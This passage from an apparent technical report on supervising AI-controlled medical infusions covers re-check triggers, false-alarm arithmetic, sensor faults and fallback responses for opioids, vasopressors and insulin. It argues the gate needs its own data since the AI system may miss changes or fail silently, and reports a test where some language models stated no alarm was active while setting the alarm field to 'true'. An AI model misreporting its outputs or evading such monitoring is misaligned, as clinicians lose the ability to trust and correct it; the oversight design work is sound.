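The response to a device fault depends on what the device was doing. If the oximeter fails, the gate has lost a measurement it needs and should re-check at once. If a pump's battery is low but the pump is plugged in, the gate can log the fault without an immediate re-check.

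### Changes to the AI system

In *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose software that would supervise a set of medical AI tools while they run. A change to a tool's model, prompt, knowledge base or rules would create a new version, and the hospital would identify everything that depends on it before release. The software would also monitor each tool's record. Repeated overrides, declining performance, bias against a group of patients or a safety event could lead to an alert, tighter restrictions, suspension or a new validation.

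The proposal uses osteoporosis care as its example and reports no software or patient data. Its treatment tool may not adjust doses, so a hospital would need to write its own rules for infusions. The useful idea for a gate is that a trigger can come from outside the patient's record. If one patient needs naloxone after the AI system raised the opioid rate, that is a reason to re-check every other infusion that the same version of the system controls.

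An update to the AI system affects many permissions at once. If a hospital installs one at noon while the system controls 30 infusions, immediate re-checks could send doctors 30 questions in the same minute. For a routine update, the old version could keep control of each running infusion until that infusion's permission expires, and the new version could take over after the next approval. But if the update corrects a dangerous fault, the old version shouldn't stay in control, and the gate should re-check the riskiest infusions first.

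A single override of the AI system needs only a log entry, since staff often have good reasons. Several overrides close together are more informative. Suppose staff normally override one in 20 of the system's rate changes, and today they override five out of 20. If overrides were independent, five or more would happen by chance on about one day in 390. But all five might concern one patient who needs an unusual dose, like the baby who set off most of the alerts in Cincinnati, in which case the gate should re-check that patient's permission. If they concern different patients, the problem is more likely to be the AI system itself.

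### Thresholds, trends and the delays they add

The simplest trigger for a vital sign is a threshold, such as fewer than ten breaths a minute. A trend rule measures the change over time. Suppose a patient's breathing rate is 16 at 14:00 and falls by two breaths a minute every hour. A rule set to trigger on a fall of three within two hours does so at 15:30, and the threshold triggers just after 17:00. But if the rate falls by only one every hour, the trend rule never triggers and the threshold eventually does, so the two work best together.

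A persistence rule requires the value to stay abnormal for a set time, which filters out a cough or a brief sensor movement. It also delays the response by the same amount of time. The equipment in the Pennsylvania opioid system added 3.8 seconds of delay, so a three-minute persistence rule would be by far the longest delay in such a loop. The designer has to subtract this delay and the others from the time available.

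Persistence rules also work poorly for some breathing problems. Weingarten and colleagues describe the typical pattern after surgery as repeated pauses with normal breathing in between. If every normal breath resets a three-minute timer, a patient can stop breathing for 40 seconds at a time all night without triggering the rule. Counting pauses per hour avoids this.

Separate thresholds for starting and ending an alarm help prevent repeated alarms when a value hovers near a limit. Suppose a patient's breathing rate reads 9, 11, 9, 11, 9 and 13 breaths a minute. With a single threshold at 10, the alarm starts three times. If it starts below 10 and ends only above 12, it starts once and ends at the last reading. Separate thresholds are especially useful when the gate's response changes the infusion, because otherwise the pump might stop and restart every few minutes.

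| Rule | Example | Delay it adds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Below 10 breaths a minute | None after the reading | Repeated alarms near the limit |
| Trend | A fall of 3 within 2 hours | The time the fall takes | Misses a slower decline |
| Persistence | Below 10 for 3 minutes | 3 minutes | Misses repeated short pauses |
| Two thresholds | Starts below 10, ends above 12 | None at the start, some at the end | The alarm outlasts the problem |

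### How common slow breathing is

*Prediction of opioid-induced respiratory depression on inpatient wards* (Khanna, Bergese and colleagues, 2020) reports the PRODIGY study of 1,335 patients on ordinary wards at 16 sites in the United States, Europe and Asia. The patients received opioids, mostly after surgery. Each had an oximeter and a capnograph, which detects each breath by measuring exhaled carbon dioxide. Staff could not see the readings and continued their usual checks every four to eight hours.

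An episode of breathing depression meant one of the following:

- five or fewer breaths a minute, for at least three minutes
- oxygen saturation of 85% or less, for at least three minutes
- exhaled carbon dioxide far outside the normal range, for at least three minutes
- a pause in breathing of more than 30 seconds
- an opioid-related breathing problem that staff noticed and treated

A committee reviewed the recordings to remove false readings. Over a median of 24 hours of monitoring, 614 patients (46%) had at least one episode.

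Most of these episodes passed without treatment. Weingarten and colleagues report that staff recognised breathing depression in only seven of the 614 patients. They estimate that about one in 1,000 patients on ordinary wards needs emergency naloxone after surgery. On these figures, about 460 of every 1,000 patients would have an episode and one would need naloxone. Some episodes probably come from long-standing sleep apnoea.

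In PRODIGY, though, patients who had an episode were about two and a half times as likely as other patients to have a complication that required rescue treatment. An episode is therefore a good reason for software to re-check the infusion, but it is seldom enough by itself to justify paging a doctor.

The count also depends heavily on how the event is defined. *Nocturnal respiratory abnormalities among ward-level postoperative patients* compares two earlier studies of slow breathing. One found it in 41% of patients with a limit of ten breaths a minute, and the other in 1.4% with a limit of six. The patients differed too, but a hospital that copies a study's threshold should still expect a different alarm count.

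### What oximeters and capnographs miss

An oximeter can give a late warning when a patient receives extra oxygen, because oxygen saturation can stay normal while breathing weakens. *Postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression monitoring in the context of supplemental oxygen* (Wen and Fu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers halved the volume of air that anaesthetised patients breathed each minute. Saturation fell in patients breathing ordinary air (about 21% oxygen) but not in those breathing 25% or 30% oxygen.

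*Incidence of postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression episodes* tested for the same problem in PRODIGY data from two US hospitals. According to Wen and Fu, pauses in breathing were 2.8 times as frequent while patients were receiving oxygen, but drops in saturation were no more common. Staff may have given oxygen to patients who were already breathing poorly, so the oxygen may not have caused the pauses. Still, the finding suggests that starting oxygen should trigger a re-check, because oxygen makes one of the gate's measurements less informative.

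A capnograph can detect pauses in breathing whether or not the patient receives oxygen. In PRODIGY, its alarm for pauses detected 95% of the episodes. This figure overstates the alarm's performance because pauses were part of the definition of an episode. The capnograph's tube also gets in the way of eating and talking, and some tubes mix the oxygen supply with the exhaled sample. In *Home Monitoring of High-Risk Individuals Receiving Opioids Post Orthopedic Surgery*, condensation in the tube made the capnograph's alarms less reliable than the oximeter's. For a patient on extra oxygen, the gate should ideally have both a capnograph and an oximeter, because they tend to fail for different reasons.

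Better detection has not clearly led to better outcomes. Weingarten and colleagues report that emergency rescues at one hospital fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges after an automated system began paging the nurse whenever a patient's oxygen saturation stayed below 80% for 30 seconds. However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and Wen and Fu note that randomised evidence has shown no reduction in deaths or transfers to intensive care. Paging the nurse may have made the difference at that hospital, since an alarm helps only if somebody responds.

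### What risk scores add

Khanna and colleagues also built a score from five patient characteristics: age, sex, sleep disorders, chronic heart failure and previous opioid use. For example, a 72-year-old man who has never taken opioids gets 12 points for age, 8 for sex and 3 for having no opioid history. His total of 23 is well above the high-risk cut-off of 15.

In the high-risk group, 65% of patients had an episode, compared with 24% in the low-risk group. The area under the curve was 0.74, which means that a randomly chosen patient who had an episode would have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

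That is useful for planning but too weak for deciding who needs watching. The high-risk cut-off caught only 52% of patients who had episodes. Lowering it to 8 points caught 86%, but also flagged 61% of patients who had none. The researchers developed and tested the score on the same patients, with statistical corrections. Medtronic, which makes the monitors, funded the study and helped analyse the data. In a later analysis, *PRODIGY score predicts respiratory depression in the post-anesthesia care unit*, patients with high scores also had more of the serious episodes in the recovery room. But Weingarten and colleagues note that nobody has validated the score for life-threatening episodes.

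The score's main limitation for a gate is that it doesn't change during the infusion. Kidney failure nearly doubled the odds of an episode when the researchers considered it alone, but it isn't one of the five facts in the score. The patient in the running case would have the same score at 14:00 as at 08:00. Wen and Fu suggest using the score to set the initial level of monitoring, then adjusting that level as drugs and breathing change. A gate could give high-risk patients a shorter first permission and then rely on triggers.

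Machine learning may eventually give earlier warnings. Wen and Fu describe a pilot study of 48 patients in which a model predicted, with about 80% accuracy, whether breathing measurements would cross a danger threshold in the next ten minutes. None of the five machine-learning studies they reviewed tested its model against episodes that clinicians had confirmed as important and opioid-related. Even a reliable ten-minute warning would be short compared with the hours that the creatinine result gives in the running case.

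### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose software checks each patient once a minute and wrongly reports a problem in 0.1% of checks. A day has 1,440 minutes:

1,440 × 0.001 = 1.44 false alarms per patient per day

In a 20-bed unit, that is about 29 false alarms a day. Now suppose that real events occur 0.05 times per patient per day, or once a day across the unit, and that the software detects 90% of them:

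0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 real alarms per patient per day

0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 1.44) = 0.03

About 3% of the alarms are real, so nurses would answer roughly 32 false alarms for each real one. The software would still miss a real event about every ten days. Raising sensitivity to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because real events are rare.

Real monitors can be much worse. Weingarten and colleagues describe an analysis of 6,130 ward patients in which an oximeter set to alarm instantly below 88% saturation, a common setting, would have sounded 148 times per patient per day. Lowering the limit to 80% and adding a 15-second delay cut this to 2.5. Many of the lost alarms were presumably triggered by real but harmless drops, but Weingarten and colleagues caution that nobody has established whether such relaxed settings are safe.

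In theory, a persistence rule nearly eliminates false alarms. If the software requires three abnormal readings in a row, and false readings are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. At that rate, the 20-bed unit would have one false alarm about every 95 years.

False readings aren't independent, however, because their causes last. An oximeter that slips off a finger at 03:00 is usually still off at 03:01. Suppose each false reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 1.44 false readings per patient per day then form about 0.72 clusters, a quarter of which last at least three minutes. This gives 0.18 false alarms per patient per day, or 3.6 per day across the unit. If every real event lasts long enough to count, 20% of alarms are real, up from 3% without the rule. The rule is well worth having, but false alarms are far more frequent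 than the one every 95 years calculated by assuming independence.

Waiting longer gives diminishing returns if the sensor stays off until someone reattaches it. Adding a second measurement that fails for different reasons helps more. When the oximeter reports low saturation, the gate can check the capnograph and, if breathing is normal, alert a nurse to check the sensor before paging a doctor. Both devices can still fail together, such as when a restless patient pulls them off.

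### Why the gate needs its own view of the patient

The AI system may miss a relevant change if it is left to report changes itself, although this would be simpler because it already reads the patient's data. At 14:00 in the running case, it could report that all is well, which would be accurate for the pain and breathing it goes by, but it may not use the creatinine result.

If the AI system misinterprets a measurement, the same mistake can affect both the dose and the report about it. If the system stops working, it sends no report, which looks the same as having nothing to report. The gate should therefore receive laboratory results, monitor readings and pump data directly, and get the AI system's version number from the software that runs it.

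The gate should carry out a re-check whenever the AI system requests one, because the system may have detected something that isn't on the list of triggers. The gate should ignore any report from the system that a re-check is unnecessary.

Even a gate that runs on separate software will repeat the AI system's mistake if both read the same faulty oximeter. At least one important trigger should therefore come from another source, such as a nurse's assessment.

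### Triggers for the 14:00 infusion

The values below are invented, and a hospital would have to set its own for each drug. At 14:00 the patient is awake, comfortable and breathing normally, so only the creatinine row triggers an immediate re-check.

| Event | Gate's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 breaths a minute for 1 minute; ends after 10 minutes above 12 | Immediate re-check | Harm can follow within minutes |
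| Three breathing pauses of over 30 seconds in an hour | Immediate re-check, repeated only if pauses become more frequent | A persistence rule would miss them |
| Nurse records that the patient is hard to wake | Immediate re-check | Sleepiness often precedes breathing failure |
| Patient starts receiving extra oxygen | Immediate re-check | The oximeter may now give a late warning |
| Creatinine above 100 | Immediate re-check | It contradicts the permission |
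| Creatinine from 90 to 100 | Next re-check within 2 hours, with a new blood test | Clearance may be falling |
| Creatinine below 90 | Log entry | Ordinary variation |
| Doctor orders a sedative or gabapentinoid | Immediate re-check, before the first dose | The permission assumes no other sedatives |
| New diagnosis of sleep apnoea | Re-check within the hour | The risk rises when the patient sleeps |
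| Total dose reaches 48 mg | Scheduled re-check, earlier if the rate rises | The gate can predict the time |
| Move to another ward | Immediate re-check, before the patient leaves | Monitoring may change |
| Doctors' handover at 20:00 | Scheduled re-check at 19:30 | The day doctor can still answer |
| No oximeter reading for 2 minutes | Immediate re-check | The gate has lost a measurement |
| Routine update to the AI system | Re-check before the new version takes control | The doctor approved version 3.1 |
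| Safety fault found in version 3.1 | Immediate re-check | The version in control may be unsafe |
| Staff override one of the AI system's rate changes | Log entry | Staff often have good reasons |
| Staff override three rate changes in 4 hours | Re-check within the hour | The AI system may not suit this patient |

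## Judging whether the patient data can be trusted

Every trigger in the list above depends on a measurement, and a measurement can be wrong, out of date or taken from another patient. The best evidence on this problem comes from automatic control of blood pressure and blood glucose. In both, software adjusts the dose based on a stream of readings, often without anyone looking at each one, so a bad reading soon leads to the wrong dose.

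### From the sensor to the dose

In automatic blood-pressure control, a monitor filters the signal from a sensor, and a controller compares the result with a target and sends a new rate to the pump. The pump delivers a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, usually noradrenaline or phenylephrine.

Many of these controllers use the same formula, which Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, tested in a computer model, on a bench and in two pigs:

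output = Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the gap between the target and the measured pressure, and Kp, Ki and Kd are fixed weights. The first term responds to the present gap and the second to a gap that persists. The third reduces the correction when the pressure is already moving quickly towards the target.

*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, the 2026 review, compares the sensors in use:

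| Sensor | New reading | Common faults |
|---|---|---|
| Arm cuff | Every 1 to 5 minutes | Movement, failed inflation, no data between readings |
| Finger cuff | Every heartbeat, with breaks to recalibrate | Movement, poor blood flow to the finger, drift |
| Arterial line, a thin tube in an artery | Every heartbeat | Air bubbles, kinks, pressure sensor at the wrong height |

The review puts the delay from a change in blood pressure to the effect of treatment at 2 to 4 minutes with an arm cuff and 10 to 30 seconds with an arterial line. The arterial-line figure can't include the full effect of the drug, because the review also gives 3 to 5 minutes for a change in a noradrenaline infusion to work. A designer should therefore add those 3 to 5 minutes to the arterial-line delay.

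Automated insulin delivery works more slowly. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, typically every few minutes, and a controller adjusts a pump that delivers insulin under the skin. Glucose in this fluid lags behind blood glucose by several minutes. Insulin acts for hours and cannot be removed once the pump has delivered it, whereas a mistaken dose of noradrenaline wears off within minutes of correction.

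### Artefacts

An artefact is a reading caused by the measuring process rather than the patient's condition. For example, when a patient shivers, the movement can shake the blood pressure cuff and the monitor shows an incorrect reading.

The vasopressor review describes an early system that staff had to interrupt in 7 of 60 patients because monitoring failed, mostly due to shivering. The source seems to be *Closed-loop feedback computer-controlled infusion of phenylephrine for maintaining blood pressure* (2007), a study of women having caesarean sections. Its abstract describes only 53 patients, so the results probably leave out the 7 whose monitoring failed. If so, the reported success rate, 94.6% of readings within 20% of the target, applies only when monitoring works.

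Software can catch many artefacts with simple rules. A range check rejects values that a living patient can't have, and a rate check rejects changes that are too fast to be real. If mean pressure jumps from 72 to 180 mmHg and returns two seconds later, somebody has probably flushed the line. The software can also wait for several readings to agree, which adds the delay described earlier for persistence rules.

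These rules need care with readings that would be dangerous if true. A breathing rate of zero could mean that the sensor has fallen off or that the patient has stopped breathing. The controller should not calculate a dose from that reading, but the gate should still send someone to the bedside.

Some monitors also produce a signal-quality score for how clean the waveform is. The review recommends giving this score to both clinicians and the controller, and making the controller more cautious when quality falls. This is particularly useful with finger cuffs, because vasopressors can narrow the blood vessels in the finger and weaken the signal used to guide the treatment.

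### Drift

Drift is a gradual error that leaves each reading looking normal. A range or rate check seldom catches it.

A fixed error, or bias, does the same harm. The pressure sensor of an arterial line has to be level with the heart, and each 10 cm that it sits too low adds about 7.5 mmHg to the reading. If staff raise the bed by 20 cm without moving the sensor, the reading will be about 15 mmHg too high. An automatic controller with a target of 70 mmHg will then reduce the noradrenaline until the screen shows 70, when the true pressure is about 55. A controller that works well hides the error because it keeps the displayed pressure normal.

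Sriram and colleagues collect evidence on how often arterial lines give wrong readings. In one study, 30.7% of cardiovascular surgery patients had an underdamped line, which exaggerates the peak of each beat, and systolic (peak) pressure read 28.5 mmHg too high on average. In a database of 10,518 anaesthesia incidents, staff attributed only 27 to arterial-pressure equipment. Six of those involved the height of the sensor. In one of the six, a patient's low pressure went unrecognised and the patient developed multiorgan failure. Reporting was voluntary, and people can report only the errors they notice, so the true number is probably higher.

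The usual way to catch bias is to take a second measurement. For instance, an arm cuff can check the arterial line every 15 minutes, and a persistent difference of more than 10 mmHg could prompt a nurse to check the height of the sensor. Cuffs are imprecise, so the software should treat a difference only as a sign that one of the two readings needs attention.

Bias also affects how to interpret performance figures. If the sensor that guides the controller also supplies the results, the trial will count a patient at 55 as on target.

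### When readings stop

The easiest way to handle a gap in the data is to keep using the last reading. This does little harm for a second or two, but the danger grows as the gap gets longer.

The formula above shows why. In their computer model, Sriram and colleagues set Kp to 0.3, Ki to 0.014 and Kd to 0.01. Suppose the signal freezes when the pressure is 10 mmHg below target. The first term is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and stays there, and the third is zero because a frozen reading doesn't change. The second grows every second:

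after 5 minutes: 0.014 × 10 × 300 = 42

The output due to the frozen gap has risen from 3 to 45, although no new patient data has arrived. Engineers call this integral windup, and a well-designed controller limits it or stops adding up the gap when the signal fails.

Limiting the size of each dose change only slows the error caused by a faulty reading. Merouani and colleagues (2008), in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, let software change the noradrenaline rate by up to 20% every seven minutes without human oversight. If a frozen low blood pressure reading triggered the maximum increase each time, the rate would double in 28 minutes and quadruple in 56.

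A blood pressure reading frozen at a normal value is dangerous because the controller leaves the infusion rate alone even if the patient's pressure falls, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. Real arterial pressure varies slightly from beat to beat, so a value that stays perfectly constant for ten seconds suggests a fault.

How long a gate can rely on an old reading depends on how quickly the patient can change. Noradrenaline has a half-life of about 2.4 minutes, so a two-minute gap in the blood pressure signal is long. A creatinine value several hours old may still be usable if the gate allows for possible changes since it was measured, as the expiry time calculation does.

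Once a reading is too old, the controller should stop calculating doses from it. Automated insulin systems then generally return to the basal rate, a steady background dose that the patient and clinician chose beforehand. This works fairly well because the rate doesn't depend on the failed sensor, and because people with type 1 diabetes need some insulin all the time. But if glucose is already low when the sensor fails, even the basal rate may be too much.

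Vasopressors have no equivalent rate that has suited the patient for weeks. Sriram and colleagues suggest a "safe mode" that runs the pump at a fixed rate within set limits and sounds a loud alarm. An average rate from the last few stable minutes would often be a better choice than the most recent rate, because the controller may have been making a large temporary correction when the signal failed.

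### Why the more elaborate controller did worse

*Evaluating an advanced double intravenous vasopressor automated system to treat hypotension* (Tan, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) compared two controllers in 94 women having caesarean sections under spinal anaesthesia, which often lowers blood pressure. Both controllers averaged readings from a finger cuff over ten seconds. The simpler one, DIVA, gave small doses of phenylephrine, or of ephedrine if the heart rate was low, whenever systolic pressure fell below its starting value.

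The advanced version, ADIVA, also accounted for the pressure trend, giving the dose within 4.5 to 13.5 seconds if pressure was falling and in 30 seconds if it was rising. It started treatment earlier too, at 110% of the starting pressure, and gave a larger dose when pressure fell below 80%.

| Measure | DIVA | ADIVA |
|---|---|---|
| Women with any reading below 80% of the starting pressure | 83.3% | 78.3% |
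| Readings below 80% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Readings between 80% and 120% | 84.9% | 74.2% |
| Typical distance from the starting pressure | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| Typical fluctuation ("wobble") | 6.3% | 8.3% |

Chance could explain the difference in the first row, but the others favour DIVA. The vasopressor review, which misquotes the wobble figures as 7.3% and 9.8%, attributes the result to ADIVA overshooting after it reacted to a trend in a noisy, unreliable signal. That is plausible, since a slope calculated over ten seconds can easily reflect a hand movement. But the trial can't confirm it, because ADIVA differed from DIVA in three ways at once. Tan and colleagues suggest that the earlier treatment and the faster doses may have increased the fluctuation. The safest lesson for a designer is to test each new feature separately, with the sensor that the hospital will use.

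The trial also shows how much the sampling rate affects the results. In an earlier trial that recorded blood pressure once a minute, almost 40% of women treated with DIVA had low blood pressure at some point. With continuous recording, 83.3% did. Tan and colleagues think the extra readings may explain the increase, because a cuff can miss a short fall between measurements.

The published results also appear to contain a missing-data error. The paper reports a mean umbilical artery pH of 6.9 with ADIVA and 5.8 with DIVA, and counts the difference as significant. Healthy newborns have a pH a little above 7.2, and 5.8 is not survivable. If two missing samples in the ADIVA group and ten in the DIVA group were entered as zero, the means and their spread would almost exactly match the published figures. A simple range check would have caught this. A gate's software needs a separate code for "missing",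 because it may treat a zero as a measurement.

### What automatic control gains over manual control

Manual control could be much better. The vasopressor review cites data showing that patients on noradrenaline spend about half their treatment time outside the target range. Sriram and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care nurses with detailed instructions took a median of 32 minutes to reach the target.

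*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomised trials of automatic noradrenaline control. Automatic control increased the share of time on target by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and reduced the share of time with low blood pressure by 18 points (8 to 29). Over two hours, that is about 41 more minutes on target and 22 fewer with low pressure.

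The trials behind these averages are small:

| Trial | Patients | Automatic v manual | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coeckelenbergh, 2024 | After major abdominal surgery | 27 v 26 | 2 hours |
| Desebbe, 2022 | After heart surgery | 20 v 17 | 2 hours |
| Joosten, 2021 | During abdominal or orthopaedic surgery | 19 v 19 | The operation |
| Joosten, 2021 | During abdominal surgery | 15 v 15 | The operation |
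| Joosten, 2024 | Severe brain injury, in intensive care | 6 v 12 | 4 hours |

The first Joosten trial in the table also automated the patients' fluids, so its benefit may not come from the vasopressor controller alone. The five trials share several investigators, and a hospital without that team's experience may get weaker results. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues describe all the pooled evidence as coming from surgery, although their table includes the brain-injury trial.

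*Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, an uncontrolled study of 12 surgical patients, found similarly close control, with systolic pressure on target 92.4% of the time. These results do not show that patients recover better. The meta-analysis found no significant difference in adverse events, and no trial found a significant difference in time in intensive care.

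The review *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* reports that in the septic-shock trial by Merouani and colleagues, shock lasted a median of 28.5 hours in 19 patients under automatic control and 57.5 hours in 20 under manual control. But the trial counted shock as over when noradrenaline was stopped, and the hospital had no nurse-led protocol for reducing the drug. Some of the benefit may therefore have come simply from reviewing the dose every seven minutes. A nurse with a good protocol could also review the dose, though less often.

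Sriram and colleagues report that automated insulin systems keep glucose on target more of the time than pumps without automatic control, and that patients using them have fewer comas from low glucose. Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by too little insulin, is rare but more common with the automated systems. The cause appears to be faults in the infusion set (the tubing and the small tube under the skin) rather than errors in the controller.

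As with the pump faults described earlier, the record of the delivered dose can then be wrong even if every glucose reading is accurate. Returning to the basal rate wouldn't help, because that insulin passes through the same faulty infusion set. The gate should flag high glucose that doesn't respond to repeated doses as a possible delivery fault and alert someone to check the infusion set.

### A gateway between devices and language models

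The controllers above receive numbers through a fixed connection. A language-model agent might instead request readings from many devices, so it needs some indication of which readings are usable. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a prototype that provides this indication. It translates data from a standard for connecting medical devices into the Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which AI agents read data and use tools.

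The agent can read measurements and alarms and can propose a change, such as setting a ventilator's oxygen to 45%. The gateway checks the proposal but never carries it out. It rejects a proposal in any of these cases:

- the device is unavailable or the reading is missing
- the device has marked the reading as invalid
- the reading is older than a set limit, five seconds in one test
- the device's state has changed since the agent made the proposal

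It also prevents a late message from overwriting a newer one. If it doesn't recognise a device's code for a measurement, it labels the measurement as unknown instead of guessing.

Gerlach and Fischer ran 14 scripted sequences of faults, delays and alarms, and the gateway responded as intended in all of them. They also gave five language models 28 tasks, three times each, and the models passed 414 of the 420 attempts. In three of the six failures, a model wrote that no alarm was active but set the machine-readable alarm field to "true", so software that read only the field would have received the wrong answer.

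One test scenario included a heart rate of 74, marked stale, and an oxygen saturation of 98%, marked invalid. Both numbers look reassuring, and the models correctly reported that neither was usable. But the readings were already labelled, so the test doesn't show that a model would detect a bad reading without a label. An ordinary program without a language model also passed all 28 tasks. All the devices were simulated, and the models were small or fairly old by late 2026.

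### Why a recent timestamp is not enough

Gerlach and Fischer caution that a recent timestamp doesn't establish that the sensor is correct, that the clocks agree or that the reading belongs to the right patient.

A monitor may resend the last arm-cuff reading every second with a new timestamp, even though the cuff last inflated four minutes ago, so the gate needs the time of the measurement as well as the time of the message. The gate should also reject future timestamps, because a four-minute-old reading will appear to come from the future if the monitor's clock is five minutes fast. A pressure sensor at the wrong height gives incorrect readings even when they are recent and arrive on time.

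Readings can also be accurate but come from the wrong patient. If two patients swap beds and the network still links each monitor to a bed number, every reading is current and accurate but describes the other patient. Gerlach and Fischer's gateway accepted a device with the right identifier and rejected three that looked similar. They point out that a matching identifier doesn't prove the device is genuine. It also can't show which patient the device is attached to. A hospital can reduce the risk by having staff scan the patient's wristband and the monitor after every move. Software can also compare the pulse from the oximeter with the heart rate from another monitor, since a lasting difference may mean the two are attached to different patients.

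### Checking the data behind the 14:00 re-check

For the opioid infusion in the running case, the checks could look like this. The values are invented.

| Data | Oldest acceptable | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 1 minute | Compare with a nurse's count every hour | Trouble between counts if the sensor is wrong |
| Oxygen saturation | 1 minute | Signal quality, and pulse against a second monitor | Weak breathing in a patient on extra oxygen |
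| Creatinine | 10 hours from when staff took the blood | Patient number on the sample, and size of the change | Kidney failure since the sample |
| Delivered dose | 1 minute | Volume pumped against volume left in the bag | Drug leaking out near the vein |
| Other sedatives | 4 hours | Pharmacy and ward records agree | A tablet the patient brought from home |

The creatinine result may be wrong, because creatinine builds up gradually and a rise from 75 to 150 in less than eight hours is unusually fast. Somebody may have mislabelled a tube. A filter designed for blood pressure might discard the result as an outlier. Discarding outliers is reasonable when another reading arrives within a second, but the next creatinine result could be a day away.

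The gate should therefore keep the result, request an urgent repeat test and use 150 until the new value arrives. If the result is wrong, the patient has an extra blood test and perhaps a temporarily lower dose. But if the gate discards a correct result, the drug level could reach 184% of the intended level by the next morning.

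## Choosing what happens when a re-check fails

A re-check fails when the gate can't confirm that a treatment should continue unchanged, either because the patient has changed or because data are missing. At 14:00 in the running example, the creatinine result contradicts the permission while the opioid is still flowing, so whatever the gate does next, including nothing, will affect the patient.

### The possible responses

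| Response | When it suits |
|---|---|
| Continue and notify | A person can decide before continuing or stopping does harm |
| Block increases | The patient tolerates the present dose, but a higher one may be unsafe |
| Reduce the dose | The drug is building up, and the patient still needs some of it |
| Return to a fixed rate | A sensor or the AI system has failed, and the patient can't do without the drug |
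| Pause | Danger is growing by the minute, and a short gap does little harm |
| Taper (reduce in steps to zero) | The treatment should end, but the patient's body has adapted to it |
| Stop | The treatment itself is the danger, such as an antibiotic that causes an allergic reaction |
| Hand over to a clinician | The decision depends on something the gate can't measure |

Blocking increases is often a sensible first step because it doesn't reduce the dose the patient is already getting. But it wouldn't solve the problem at 14:00, because the drug level is rising even though the infusion rate is constant. It would also be dangerous for a patient who needs more noradrenaline because their blood pressure is falling.

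Choosing the fallback is a medical decision, so the doctor who approves the infusion should approve the fallback too. The pump should store the fallback, because it may have to act when the network is down.

Staff and patients may have their own views on what a machine should do without being asked. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project studied what kinds of safety assurance patients, healthcare professionals and regulators require of these systems in intensive care. A hospital could start by asking its night nurses what they would expect the pump to do when a re-check fails.

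### Why no single default is safe

Stopping an opioid usually lowers the immediate danger, but stopping noradrenaline can be fatal. Noradrenaline has a half-life of 2.4 minutes, so about 24% of it remains five minutes after the pump stops, and 6% after ten. A patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug can collapse in that time.

The opioid in the running example now has a half-life of six hours, so 89% remains an hour after the pump stops. A short pause therefore reduces pain relief only slightly. It also does little to help a patient who is already barely breathing, so staff have to support the patient's breathing and may need to give naloxone.

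The harm of stopping also depends on how long the treatment has lasted. A patient who has had opioids for weeks can go into withdrawal, and suddenly ending a long infusion of midazolam can cause agitation or seizures. The sedative propofol wears off quickly, so a patient on a ventilator may wake with a tube in the throat.

Even a rule based on one measurement can stop the wrong drug. Sriram and colleagues cite a registry in which 6% of patients with neurological emergencies had to stop drugs that lower blood pressure because their pressure had fallen too far. Stopping was reasonable because the drugs were lowering the pressure. But a gate that stopped every blood-pressure drug when the pressure was low would also stop noradrenaline, which the patient would need to raise it.

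### Comparing harm with arrival time

A designer can choose a response by estimating how soon continuing the action would cause serious harm, how soon stopping it would, and how long staff need to arrive and act. The arrival time should be realistic for a busy night. The times below are illustrative.

| Situation | Harm of continuing | Harm of stopping | Staff arrive in | Response until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
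| Opioid, creatinine doubled, patient well | Overdose, in hours | Pain, in hours | 30 minutes | Continue, block increases, notify |
| Opioid, six breaths a minute | Breathing stops, in minutes | Pain, in hours | 5 minutes | Pause, emergency call |
| Noradrenaline, permission expired, pressure steady | Little for several hours | Collapse, in minutes | 10 minutes | Continue, notify |
| Noradrenaline, pressure signal lost | Pressure too high or low, in minutes | Collapse, in minutes | 5 minutes | Fixed rate, loud alarm |
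| Midazolam for a week, approval expired | Too much sedation, in hours | Withdrawal, in hours to days | 30 minutes | Continue, notify, taper if the doctor ends it |

If staff can arrive before either continuing or stopping the drug would cause harm, the gate can leave the decision to them. Otherwise, the gate should reduce or pause the drug if continuing it would cause harm sooner, and keep it running if stopping it would cause harm sooner.

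When the noradrenaline signal is lost, both harms can occur before staff arrive. A fixed rate is the least bad choice, but the main protection is having someone nearby. The gate should therefore not let such an infusion start under automatic control unless a trained person can reach the bed within a stated number of minutes. If staffing later falls too low to meet that limit, that should trigger a re-check.

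### How SEDASYS responded to oversedation

SEDASYS was a machine that gave propofol to adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes its design and its main trial. The machine measured blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and oxygen saturation. It also tested whether patients were responsive by prompting them to squeeze a handset. A clinician set the dose rate, and the machine's response to a problem depended on the type of alarm:

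- **Early signs of trouble**, such as oxygen saturation down to 92%: it paused the propofol and restarted it at a lower rate once the reading recovered.
- **Low oxygen or a halt in breathing**, at the more serious alarm level: it stopped the propofol, and a clinician had to restart it.
- **Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure**: it sounded an alarm but left the dose alone.

The FDA explains the last response with the example of low blood pressure. This may come from a vasovagal reaction, the reflex behind ordinary fainting, in which case reducing the propofol might be the wrong treatment. SEDASYS therefore acted on its own only when it detected signs closely linked to oversedation.

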